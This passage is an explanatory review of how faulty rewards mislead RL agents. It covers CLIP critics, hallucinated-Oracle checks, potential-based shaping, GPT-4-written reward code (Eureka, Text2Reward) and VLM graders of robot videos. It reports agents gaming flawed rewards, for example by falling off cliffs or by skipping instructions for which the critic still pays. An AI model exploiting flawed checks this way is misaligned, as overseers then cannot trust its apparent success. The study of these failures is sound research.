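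Llama's reward did influence where the agent went, and small changes to the prompt's wording could alter that. The researchers rewrote Llama's prompt with nearly the same meaning. Among other changes, the new prompt asked for a comment on uncertainty and called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". With the new reward, the agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle, although the faulty check was still in place. The two prompts led to similar performance on the ordinary task of maximizing the score, so a test on that task would not have revealed the difference.

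The corrected check counts finding the Oracle only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Under this check, and with the original prompt, Motif's agent still found the Oracle, but less often than the old check had recorded.

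## Rewards for instructions the agent did not carry out

With the hallucinated Oracle, a faulty check in the game's code gave the reward. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied a critic that gave such rewards itself. The agent had a walkthrough, a list of instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder", and the critic rewarded behaviour that resembled the current instruction. The true reward came only at the final goal, which an untrained agent almost never reaches.

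In Huang and colleagues' experiments, agents with a critic mostly did worse than agents without one, even though the extra rewards should in principle help a lot. They model early learning as a blind search whose duration grows with the square of the distance $D$ to a good policy. If the critic divides the search into four equal stages, the total time falls from $D^2$ to $4 \times (D/4)^2 = D^2/4$.

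### An angle as a reward

The critic used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, and its training moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together. Write $E(\tau)$ for the embedding of the agent's recent behaviour and $E(l)$ for that of the instruction. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

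$$r = \frac{E(\tau) \cdot E(l)}{\lVert E(\tau) \rVert \, \lVert E(l) \rVert} .$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Reward-Zero* (2026), which still uses CLIP for rewards, reports that computing them takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, compared with 2 seconds for a VLM to write a caption. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), CLIP rewards were good enough for most of the tasks tried, although some of them required the largest public CLIP model.

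A cosine measures overall resemblance, so the detail that decides the outcome may contribute very little to it. A crude embedding that counts words shows this. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share three of their four words, so their cosine is 0.75, even if the pills have very different effects. If the instruction is "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", an agent that only picks up a tool gets 0.79 without fixing the machine. If the instruction is to turn off the machinery and then perform maintenance, an agent that does the two in the wrong order gets a perfect 1.

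The example tasks come from Huang and colleagues. The word counts are only an illustration, since CLIP learns far richer features, but the researchers found the same weaknesses in CLIP. They call the first "state entanglement" and the other two "composition insensitivity".

The critic judged one instruction at a time and moved on to the next once the agent had collected 2 points for it. Four steps scored at 0.5 each would be enough, so an agent could get through an instruction without carrying it out.

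### Doctored pairs and a map of rewards

Huang and colleagues used three environments. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game of ladders, keys and traps, for which they wrote 97 instructions. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. In Minigrid, the agent has to find several objects in a set of rooms and touch them in the right order. They fine-tuned CLIP on expert play, with 80,000 pairs of behaviour and instruction for Minigrid and for Crafter, but only about 300 for Montezuma.

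They then altered matching pairs of videos and instructions so that the two no longer matched. They ran the video backwards, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped the order of two clips, or removed one clip and kept both instructions. The critics still gave these pairs high scores, even though their fine-tuning had included similar pairs as examples of mismatches.

Next, the researchers mapped where the critic gave rewards during training. In Montezuma, the agent was supposed to grab a key and leave the room, but it collected rewards over large parts of the room, including for falling off cliffs. A falling agent may pass close to places it was instructed to reach. In the other two games, the view moves with the agent, so the researchers counted how many steps before the goal each reward arrived and found that many came too early. In Minigrid, the critic also missed many real successes,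 probably because the game's abstract shapes look nothing like the photographs CLIP was trained on.

The paper's definition of a false positive includes any reward for an instruction the agent hasn't completed, so some of these early rewards may have been for real progress.

Agents trained with the Crafter critics scored worse than a test of the critics on recorded play would have suggested. The critics would have looked excellent in such a test, since 98% of the pairs they accepted were true matches. An agent's score is a kind of average of its success rates across subtasks, and "curiosity" is a bonus for observations unlike earlier ones.

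| Agent learns from | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game's reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Game's reward and curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Game's reward and a critic that sees one frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Game's reward and a critic that sees several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Minigrid is the clearest case. In Montezuma, no agent got far because training lasted 8 million frames and mastering the game takes about a billion. In Crafter, the walkthrough was part of the problem. It gave a fixed order of steps towards a diamond and no advice for an agent under attack by zombies, so even a critic with perfect perception might have held the agent back.

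### False positives against false negatives

To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with programs that read the true state of Montezuma. One program left some percentage of the subgoals unrewarded. Another rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time bonus of 0.1 at each of a set of wrong places that covered the same percentage of the map. The wrong bonuses did more damage. However, the comparison isn't quite even, because a map has far more places than subgoals. With 10 subgoals and 1,000 places, for example, 10% would mean one missing reward but 100 false ones.

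Another test used three rooms of the game, with a particular door as the goal. The middle column shows how much reward the agent earned over all of training, so faster learning gives a higher number.

| Agent learns from | Reward over training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Game's reward only | none | 0% |
| Perfect critic | 0.287 | 100% |
| Curiosity | 0.550 | 100% |
| Curiosity and a perfect critic | 0.608 | 100% |
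| Curiosity and a critic that also pays near the right places | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Curiosity and a critic that ignores the order of instructions | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The critic in the last row gave the reward for the final instruction, "walk left to the door", at any time, so agents kept walking to the door without the key they needed to open it.

Huang and colleagues treat the agent with curiosity alone as one whose critic misses every success. It did much better than the agents with false positives, so they conclude that false positives are worse than missed successes. But in the first two rows, where the agents had no curiosity, the agent whose critic never gave a reward stayed at 0%, while the one with a perfect critic reached 100%. Missed rewards therefore do little harm only if something else keeps the agent exploring.

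(Curiosity alone also beat the perfect critic alone. The curious agent discovered that it could jump straight to a rope, whereas the walkthrough sent agents by way of a ladder and a conveyor belt.)

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reported a similar result earlier. Performance fell sharply as random false positives became more common, while false negatives did much less harm. Here too, equal error rates don't produce equal numbers of errors, because an agent early in training mostly fails and so has more chances to receive a false positive.

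The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues help explain why some false positives are worse than others. When their checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", models put the word before mostly correct reasoning, and progress only levelled off. "Python", which led to collapse, appeared in answers with made-up numbers. The researchers repeated this with many three-word phrases and looked at how good the answers containing each phrase were before training. Common phrases that appeared in worse answers than average led to collapse, while rare ones tended to die out. A reward for falling off a cliff looks like the kind that leads to collapse, because an untrained agent falls often and falling doesn't bring it closer to its goal.

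### Why an overestimate can cost more

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Let $V^*(s)$ be the reward that a perfect player can still expect from state $s$. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, $N$ steps away, then $V^*(s) = \gamma^N$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 100 steps from the goal is worth 0.37. A critic that credits the agent with an instruction it skipped might place the agent 20 steps from the goal and value the state at 0.82.

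Treat the critic's score as an estimate $h(s)$ of $V^*(s)$. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan had shown in 2021 that the loss caused by a poor estimate is at most a constant times

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t) - h(s_t)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t) - \tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big] .$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\pi$ is the agent's current policy, $\beta$ is a number from 0 to 1 that is lower when the critic has more influence, and $\tilde V^*$ is the best achievable value when the critic's rewards count too. Underestimates raise the first sum only in states that the best policy visits. Overestimates raise the second sum in states that the agent visits, and the agent visits those states because the critic overrates them, so the error can reinforce itself.

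The second sum can't be positive if $h$ is "pessimistic", meaning that in every state some action satisfies

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')] \ge h(s) .$$

Huang and colleagues prove that a single overestimate can break this condition. A missed reward can also break it. If $h$ is correct in one state and wrongly zero in the only state that can follow, no action in the first state justifies its estimate, even though $h$ never overestimates. So the argument favours consistently low scores, which isn't quite the same as favouring false negatives. It also compares upper limits on the loss, and the actual loss may be well below them.

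The argument also assumes that the current state shows whether the agent has carried out an instruction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for a critic that judges several frames. They concede that their tasks may exaggerate the harm of false positives because rewards are so rare, and that credit for partial success can sometimes help an agent explore.

### BiMI

The researchers' fix, BiMI (short for "binary mutual information"), makes rewards harder to get. The agent receives one reward per instruction, and only after the score passes a threshold $\hat q$. They set $\hat q$ so that about 90% of known true matches would pass. This limits false negatives on similar data but sets no fixed limit on false positives.

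Second, BiMI pays less for instructions that the critic recognizes all the time:

$$r_{\text{BiMI}} = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{score} \ge \hat q] - p(l),\ 0\big) ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $p(l)$ is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the score for instruction $l$ passed the threshold. If the critic sees ladder-climbing in 60% of all steps, a climb earns only 0.4.

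These are the results for the critic that sees one frame.

| | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original critic | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Threshold and single payment | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Original critic and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Full BiMI and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI nearly eliminated the rewards for falling off cliffs, and it tripled the score in Minigrid. The frequency penalty hurt the agent in Crafter, where it has to repeat actions such as drinking water to survive. Compared with curiosity alone, adding the repaired critic clearly helped only in Montezuma (0.267 against 0.174). The two were about level in Minigrid, and in Crafter the agent did better without the critic.

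*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) had already applied a threshold to CLIP's output, after comparing the instruction with a set of alternatives. This should help distinguish the red pill from the blue one, provided the blue one is among the alternatives. *VLAW* (2026) uses a much newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This threshold produced far fewer false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

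### Paying for changes in the score

A stricter critic still makes mistakes, and an agent can still profit from them. Potential-based shaping, the method behind the robot arm's bonuses, limits that profit by paying only for changes in the critic's score $\Phi$:

$$F = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) .$$

In an invented room, the critic scores the start at 0.2, a ledge at 0.5 and falling off the ledge at 0.8. A fall returns the agent to the start. For simplicity, $\gamma = 1$.

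| Move | Paid the new state's score | Paid the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Start to ledge | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ledge to falling | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Falling to start | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Whole loop | 1.5 | 0 |

If leaving the room earns a true reward of 1, an agent rewarded with the critic's score does better by repeatedly falling off the ledge than by leaving. Rewarding the agent for the change in score instead removes any gain from this loop, however wrong the critic is about falling.

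The best policy also depends only on the true reward when rewards are discounted, provided that $\Phi$ is zero when the attempt ends. Otherwise, an agent could gain 0.6 by ending its attempt in mid-fall.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this method and traced some well-known "bugs" in earlier bonus schemes to other kinds of added reward. They also proved that potential differences are the only added rewards that are safe in every environment. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several learning algorithms, these rewards have the same effect as using the potential to set the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. With those algorithms, a bad critic gives the agent bad initial estimates, which experience can correct.

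In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko tested how bad the guess can be. A simulated robot arm had to open a door. In place of a VLM, a program compared pairs of images using the true positions of the gripper and the door, then flipped a fixed percentage of its answers. A model trained on these answers supplied $\Phi$. They trained 20 robots at each level of accuracy.

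When more than half of the labels were wrong, the robots tended to learn more slowly at first than robots given only the true reward. Clear gains in speed began when about 60% of the labels were right. By the end, even robots with every label wrong were ahead of those given only the true reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected bonuses make a robot explore more. With only the true reward, many robots never reach the goal by chance and so learn nothing.

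On four tasks, labels from a real 16-billion-parameter VLM were only 48% to 59% accurate, and the model preferred whichever image came second in at least 80% of comparisons. Using VLM labels as a potential helped at least slightly on all seven tasks in the study, but adding the output of a reward model trained on such labels directly to the true reward interfered with learning on three of them.

The method needs a true task reward, because if the critic's differences are the only rewards, every policy earns the same total and there is nothing to learn.

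Having the true reward some of the time may be enough. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checkers with a correct one. Using the correct checker on every tenth training step was mostly enough where progress would otherwise have levelled off. They needed it on every second step to prevent a collapse.

### Newer critics

CLIP dates from 2021 and only measures resemblance. Newer models can reason about what has happened and are much better at judging progress. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed seven models pairs of unfinished attempts at the same task, in text environments for household chores and science experiments. The models picked the more advanced attempt 92.5% of the time on average, though the researchers had removed nearly tied pairs from the chores set. Placing a single attempt on a list of milestones was harder, with 74.7% correct.

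Zhao and colleagues then rewarded agents for changes in the milestone score as well as for the true outcome. Success rates rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all six comparisons. They don't claim the 1999 guarantee, because they discount later rewards more heavily than the formula for $F$ does, so the intermediate scores no longer cancel. If each reward counted half as much as the one before it, an agent at the start would gain about 0.34 from the loop over the ledge and nothing from standing still.

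Newer critics still react to wording. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had VLMs score 2,390 robot videos from 1 to 5 and varied only the phrasing of the instruction. In one case, the instruction "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a version that began with "After picking radish" led to scores of 1 and 5 for the same video. The next table shows how often a model gave the same video both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) when one wording described the action and the other described the result.

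| Critic | Videos with contradictory scores |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% |
| RoboReward 4B, trained to score robot videos | 8.6% |

Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably more consistent. A consistent critic can also be wrong, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by about one point on average. Modern video graders also still give false positives, like the toy monkey in *RoboReward*. But when Jeung and colleagues had the critics choose the best of 20 attempts, the ones that contradicted themselves more often tended to choose worse attempts. Averaging the scores over several phrasings helped somewhat, and training helped more. After a small model was trained on correct scores, with a penalty for disagreeing with itself, its rate of contradictions fell from 20.0% to 5.7%.

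## Reward code written by language models for simulated robots

Reward code for simulated robots computes the same reward from the same state every time, whereas a VLM's scores can change with the wording of the instruction. The code also uses the true coordinates of the robot and the objects instead of interpreting an image. But the language model that writes the code can misunderstand what the numbers mean, such as where a height is measured from or whether a joint's position is an angle or a length, and the program then repeats the mistake at every step of training.

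### How Eureka writes and revises a reward

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write rewards for 29 simulated tasks, such as making a humanoid run or a robot hand turn an object. Their method works like this:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task, some general advice on rewards, and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations.
2. It writes 16 reward functions. Each one also has to report its separate terms, such as one for closeness and one for speed.
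3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each function that runs.
4. A success measure written by people scores the policies. For the humanoid, this is the distance gained at each step.
5. For the best function, GPT-4 gets a list of how each term and the success measure changed during training. It then writes 16 revised functions.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of this and restarted the search five times, which allows 400 reward functions per task. The final rewards did at least as well as those of the benchmarks' designers on 24 of the 29 tasks, and the average improvement was 52%. In one task, two robot hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. They succeeded 11% of the time with the designers' reward and 91% of the time with a version that GPT-4 had revised once.

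The comparison isn't quite even. The training settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka had the advantage of selecting its rewards with the same measure later used to score them.

The feedback itself clearly helped here, whereas in Blocksworld much of its benefit seemed to come from having more guesses. Two rounds of 16 reward functions gave better results than 32 first attempts, and the average score fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 saw only the success measure without the separate reward terms.

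The source code can correct a loose task description. One task is described as opening a cabinet door, but the variable names refer to a drawer, and GPT-4's published reward measures how far the drawer is open. However, the extract of the code leaves out most of the simulator, so it may include the variable for an object's height but not the height of the table.

### A cube that starts on a table

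Here is a constructed example. A robot has to lift a 4 cm cube 20 cm off a table that is 75 cm high. The simulator gives the height $z$ of the cube's centre above the floor, which is 0.77 m at the start and 0.97 m after a correct lift. The language model wrongly assumes that $z$ is the height above the table. It could still write the height reward in several ways:

| Behaviour | $z$ | Reward $z$ | Reward $\min(z/0.2,\ 1)$ | Reward $-\lvert z - 0.2 \rvert$ | Correct reward $-\lvert z - 0.97 \rvert$ |
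|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cube on the table | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1 | −0.57 | −0.20 |
| Lifts the cube by 20 cm | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Knocks the cube onto the floor | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 | −0.18 | −0.95 |

With the plain reward $z$, the wrong assumption does no harm, because it shifts every height by the same amount and lifting still scores highest. With the capped reward, the reward is already at its maximum before the robot moves. Lifting the cube adds nothing, so with even a tiny penalty for effort, leaving it alone scores higher. With the reward $-\lvert z - 0.2 \rvert$, knocking the cube off the table scores higher than either leaving it there or lifting it.

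### Mistakes in published reward code

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, also had GPT-4 write reward code for simulated robots. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as, or better than, policies trained on rewards written by experts. The researchers read 100 programs GPT-4 wrote from a description alone and 100 it wrote after seeing one example from another task.

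| Result | Description only | With an example |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an attribute that belongs to a different class of object | 6% | 4% |
| Invents an attribute that doesn't exist | 3% | 2% |
| Has a syntax error or mismatched array shapes | 3% | 3% |
| Imports the wrong package function | 1% | 1% |
| Runs without error | 87% | 90% |

The first two rows are mistakes about the environment, since the program looks for information where the simulator doesn't store it. These mistakes are easy to catch because the program usually stops with an error message. When Xie and colleagues fed these messages back to GPT-4, the error rate fell from about 10% to nearly zero. But they counted any program that ran as correct, so all three faulty rewards for the cube on the table would count as correct.

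One of their published programs contains a small mistake of the same kind. The task is to lift a cube by 20 cm. The simulator measures the height of the cube's centre, which starts 2 cm above the surface, so the experts' success test requires a height of at least 22 cm. GPT-4's reward is highest at 20 cm, which still counts as a failure. At 22 cm the reward is only 0.006 lower, so a policy that overshoots slightly would still pass. After seeing an example, GPT-4 wrote a program that correctly subtracts the extra 2 cm.

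Reward code can also mishandle units. GPT-4 wrote identical code for opening a cabinet door and pulling out a drawer. The code multiplies the joint's movement by 0.4, but a door's movement is measured in radians and a drawer's in metres. Opening the door a quarter turn (1.57 radians) adds 0.63 to the reward, while pulling the drawer out 30 cm adds 0.12. The code also adds 1.0 whenever the handle is at rest, so a robot that starts pulling the drawer at first loses much more reward than it gains.

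Eureka's published rewards contain subtler errors. Several tasks require a robot hand to turn an object to a target orientation, which the simulator stores as four numbers called a quaternion. Every orientation has two quaternions, $q$ and $-q$. If $d$ is the dot product of the object's quaternion and the target's, both $d = 1$ and $d = -1$ mean a perfect match, and $d = 0$ means that the object is half a turn off. Two of GPT-4's rewards for this task use these rotation terms:

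$$r_1 = e^{-20\,\lvert d - 1 \rvert / 2}, \qquad r_2 = e^{-0.5\,\min(d,\ 1 - d)} .$$

| Object's orientation | $d$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 120° off | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.78 |
| 180° off | 0 | almost 0 | 1 |
| Matches the target, opposite sign | −1 | almost 0 | 1.65 |

The first term gives almost nothing for half of all perfect matches. The second gives as much reward to an object that is half a turn off as to one that matches, but its highest value belongs to a correct orientation, so a policy could learn the task from it. This reward scored 45% above the human one. Ma and colleagues present it as a case where Eureka found a principle that may be counterintuitive to humans. The comment in the code suggests that, at least for the rotation term, the simpler explanation is a mistake. According to the comment, the $\min$ keeps the value between 0 and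 1, which is false when $d$ is negative.

GPT-4 later added a penalty for fast spinning to the first reward. When the object's speed $\omega$ is above 5, the penalty is $e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$, which shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 to 0.00005 at 6.

Reward code that misdescribes the physics can still produce the intended behaviour. In Text2Reward, GPT-4 wrote a backflip reward for Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. The code treats fast rotation of the foot joint as a sign of a flip, although the foot can move without the body turning over. The researchers watched 100 attempts by the trained policy and judged all of them to be backflips.

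### What the training statistics can reveal

Some mistakes that don't crash the program show up in the numbers GPT-4 gets back. With the capped reward for the cube on the table, the height term would stay at 1.00 throughout training while the success rate stayed at zero. Eureka prompts GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or drop a term that hardly changes, so it would probably look at this one.

With the reward that favours the floor, the height term would rise from −0.57 to −0.18 as the policy learned to knock the cube off the table, which would look like progress. Only the success rate would reveal a problem, and GPT-4 would have to work out the cause without a picture of the cube on the floor.

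Flat values can also mislead. In one of Eureka's rewards for the running humanoid, a term for upright posture stayed near 3.27, and GPT-4 concluded that it had little effect. The term was $e^h$, where $h$ is the height of the torso, so the torso stayed at about 1.18 m. That's also what the numbers would look like if the robot was already upright. (The revised reward scored higher, 4.37 against 3.79, so the conclusion did no visible harm.)

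The loop selects reward code by its score, so a mistake that doesn't lower the score can survive. After GPT-4 added the faulty penalty for spinning, the hand's score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 successes in a row. Eureka trains only one policy on each candidate during the search, so the rise may have been luck, but the loop counts it as an improvement either way.

Even the task descriptions can be wrong. For DoorOpenInward, GPT-4 was told that the task was to close an open door, but success requires the door handle distance to be greater than 0.5. For DoorCloseInward, it was told that the task was to open a closed door, but success requires a distance below 0.5. A reward that followed these descriptions would train the robot to do the opposite of what success requires, and only a low success rate would reveal the error.

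### Depending on a human measure of success

The loop can correct a wrong reward only if the success measure is right. Suppose the measure for the cube on the table also counts any height more than 0.2 m above the floor as a success. Every attempt then passes from the first step, even if the robot never moves, so the loop finds no error to correct.

A measure can also be accurate but incomplete. Ma and colleagues had a person comment on the humanoid's running in ordinary language, and GPT-4 used the comments to revise the reward. The new policy ran a bit slower, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the policy with the best distance score. The new policy's gait was safer and more stable, which the distance score doesn't capture.

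Text2Reward uses comments from people who watch videos of the trained robot. In one task, the robot had to stack one cube on another and let go. A person reported that it never released the cube, which told GPT-4 exactly which part of the task was missing. With a few such comments, success on this task rose from zero to nearly 100%. The gain was smaller when the first reward was poor. (A VLM could watch the video instead, but it may misjudge what happened.)

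In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) make this dependence their main objection to Eureka. They argue that Eureka revises rewards automatically but can't define good performance on its own. They also note that source code may be unavailable, for example when the agent acts in the real world.

Their own system, LEARN-Opt, needs neither. It starts from a written description of the system to be controlled and the goal. Language models write the rewards, then write their own performance measures and use them to rank the trained policies. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to Eureka's or better, though the average candidate failed and they needed several runs to find good ones.

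This saves people work but removes a check. A model that wrongly thinks the cube's height is zero at the table can make that mistake in both the reward and the measure. Asking several models helps only if they don't all misread the description in the same way. A person writing the measure could make the same mistake, but would have a separate chance to notice it.

### When the real robot has different physics

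Even a correct success measure applies only to the environment where it is computed. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) trained policies for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, and tested them on a real 5-metre track. The policy from ordinary Eureka didn't get the real robot to walk at all.

A simulated robot can raise its score by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. If the score depends only on speed, Eureka will tend to choose reward functions that allow this. DrEureka therefore tells GPT-4 to include safety terms, such as one for smooth movement.

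The other reason is that friction, motor strength and similar properties differ between the simulator and the real robot. A common remedy is domain randomization, which varies these properties during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of values. The range may not include the real robot's values if it's too narrow, and some simulated worlds may be impossible to walk in if it's too wide.

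DrEureka chooses the ranges in three steps:

1. It takes the policy trained with the safer reward and changes one physical property at a time, leaving the rest at their default values. For each property, it records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
2. GPT-4 reads these limits, picks the properties to vary, and chooses a range for each within the limits. For bounciness it chose the lower half, explaining that the task wasn't about bouncing.
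3. GPT-4 does this 16 times, and the training algorithm produces a new policy for each set of ranges.

These are the results on the real track. All rows except the first two use DrEureka's reward.

| Training set-up | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward and ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Ordinary Eureka | 0 | 0 |
| No variation in physics | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4 chooses ranges without any limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
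| Random ranges within the tested limits | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| The full tested limits | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 policies | 1.66 | 4.64 |

The safer reward made the biggest difference, taking the robot from standstill to 1.21 m/s without any variation in physics. DrEureka's ranges added 0.45 m/s on average. GPT-4's general knowledge of physics was not enough to choose the ranges. Without the tested limits, 15 of its 16 policies moved so dangerously that they often triggered the robot's protective shutdown. GPT-4 did better than random choice when it was given the limits.

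The tests change one property at a time, so they can't show whether the policy copes with a slippery floor and weak motors together. They also take place in the simulator, so they can't reveal a physical effect that the simulator leaves out. A policy can sometimes still work on the real robot despite such an omission. Ma and colleagues trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, although their simulator couldn't properly model a soft, bouncy ball. The real robot, with a strap for safety, stayed on for 15.4 seconds on average.

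DrEureka also cannot predict which of its 16 policies will work best on hardware. The best one walked at 1.83 m/s, but the researchers had to try all 16 on the real robot to find it.

### Reward design in 2026

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of Eureka, which revises only the best reward from the latest round. If that round went badly, the search loses a better reward from an earlier one. R2E keeps the five best rewards found so far. It uses Qwen3-Max, a more recent language model from Alibaba, in three roles. In the first, the model looks for unusual new rewards; in the second, it makes cautious changes to the best reward; and in the third, it combines parts of two good rewards. The search uses the first role more at the start and shifts towards the other two.

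Chang and colleagues ran Eureka with Qwen3-Max as well. The table shows scores for four of their six tasks in the IsaacGym simulator, and higher scores are better.

| Reward | Ant (running) | Allegro hand | Cabinet | Shadow hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 6.33 | 11.4 | 0.12 | 6.94 |
| Eureka | 6.59 | 19.2 | 0.38 | 4.93 |
| R2E | 7.26 | 23.4 | 1.00 | 8.96 |

On a scale where the human-written rewards score 1, R2E averages 2.49 over the six tasks and Eureka averages 1.46. Much of this gap comes from the cabinet task, because robots trained with the human-written reward almost never opened the cabinet. Without that task, the averages are 1.36 and 1.13. Eureka did worse than the human-written reward on the Shadow hand task, so a newer model didn't make the original method reliable.

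R2E still gives the model the environment's code and uses a supplied task measure to decide which rewards to keep. LEARN-Opt had produced rewards without either a year earlier. But a model that revises a reward cautiously can make it smoother without checking what its numbers mean. If R2E's model wrongly measured the cube's height from the table, the success measure would still be needed to reveal the mistake.

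## Grading videos of real robots

Reward code can read a cube's position from a simulator, but a real robot has no simulator, so a person often has to watch each attempt and record whether it worked. *RoboReward*, published in January 2026, tests whether a VLM can do this job instead. Researchers at Stanford and UC Berkeley compared 22 VLMs, including two critics they had trained themselves (RoboReward 4B and 8B, with 4 and 8 billion parameters), on videos of real robots. They then trained a robot arm with a critic's scores.

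### A progress score from 1 to 5

The critic reads the instruction, watches the whole attempt and scores the state at the end.

| Score | State at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the task has changed |
| 2 | There is a small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | There is good progress, but the robot missed a major requirement or several requirements |
| 4 | The robot missed one minor requirement |
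| 5 | The robot met every requirement |

The researchers chose this scale after an experiment with simulated robot arms. They trained VLMs to give a success verdict, a continuous progress value or a progress score in five steps, and used each type of output as a reward. The arms learned nearly as well from both kinds of progress score as from the true reward, but clearly worse from the success verdicts. The researchers chose five steps because people can label them more consistently than a continuous value.

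The line between scores of 3 and 4 is not always obvious. Under the instructions for checking labels, a gripper that still holds the object at the end may count as a minor flaw, but handling the wrong object is a major one.

### Turning successes into failures

Public collections of robot videos mostly show successes, because people recorded them as demonstrations for robots to imitate. A critic trained only on successes could give every video a 5 and never be wrong. The researchers therefore made failures out of the successes in two ways.

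In counterfactual relabelling, the researchers kept the video and changed the instruction. Suppose a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction had been to put the pepper on a shelf, the same video would show partial progress, since the robot did move the pepper. If the instruction had been to clean the pot, the video would show a complete failure. The researchers also cut videos short and kept the instruction, so that a video might end with the pepper still in the air.

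GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the new instructions, and a small Qwen model wrote them. GPT-5 mini then checked the scores and rejected the examples that failed. The researchers added natural failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials that people had scored, which gave them 45,072 training examples. For the test set, RoboRewardBench, a person also checked every example against its video, and the researchers drew the final 2,831 from those that passed.

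### What the average error measures

The benchmark ranks critics by mean absolute error, the average distance between the critic's score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \hat r_i - r_i \rvert .$$

If the correct scores for four videos are 5, 1, 3 and 4, and the critic gives 5, 3, 3 and 3, it is off by 0, 2, 0 and 1, so its average error is 0.75. A critic that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common.

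This measure treats false positives and false negatives alike, and it can hide large differences between critics. Suppose four videos show complete failures and four show successes. A critic that gives every failure a 2 and every success a 4 has an error of 1.0, and so does a critic that gives two of the failures a 5 and scores the other six videos correctly. But the first critic always scores a success above a failure, while the second gives full marks to half of the failures.

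These are the results for some of the 22 models. The overall figure is an average over 23 data sets, most of which come from different laboratories. Each data set counts equally, although RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 videos.

| Rank | Critic | Overall error | Error on RoboArena | Lowest and highest error on any data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.100, 1.394 |
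| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.158, 1.592 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.211, 1.366 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.330, 1.933 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 | 0.283, 1.789 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.420, 1.423 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.300, 2.070 |

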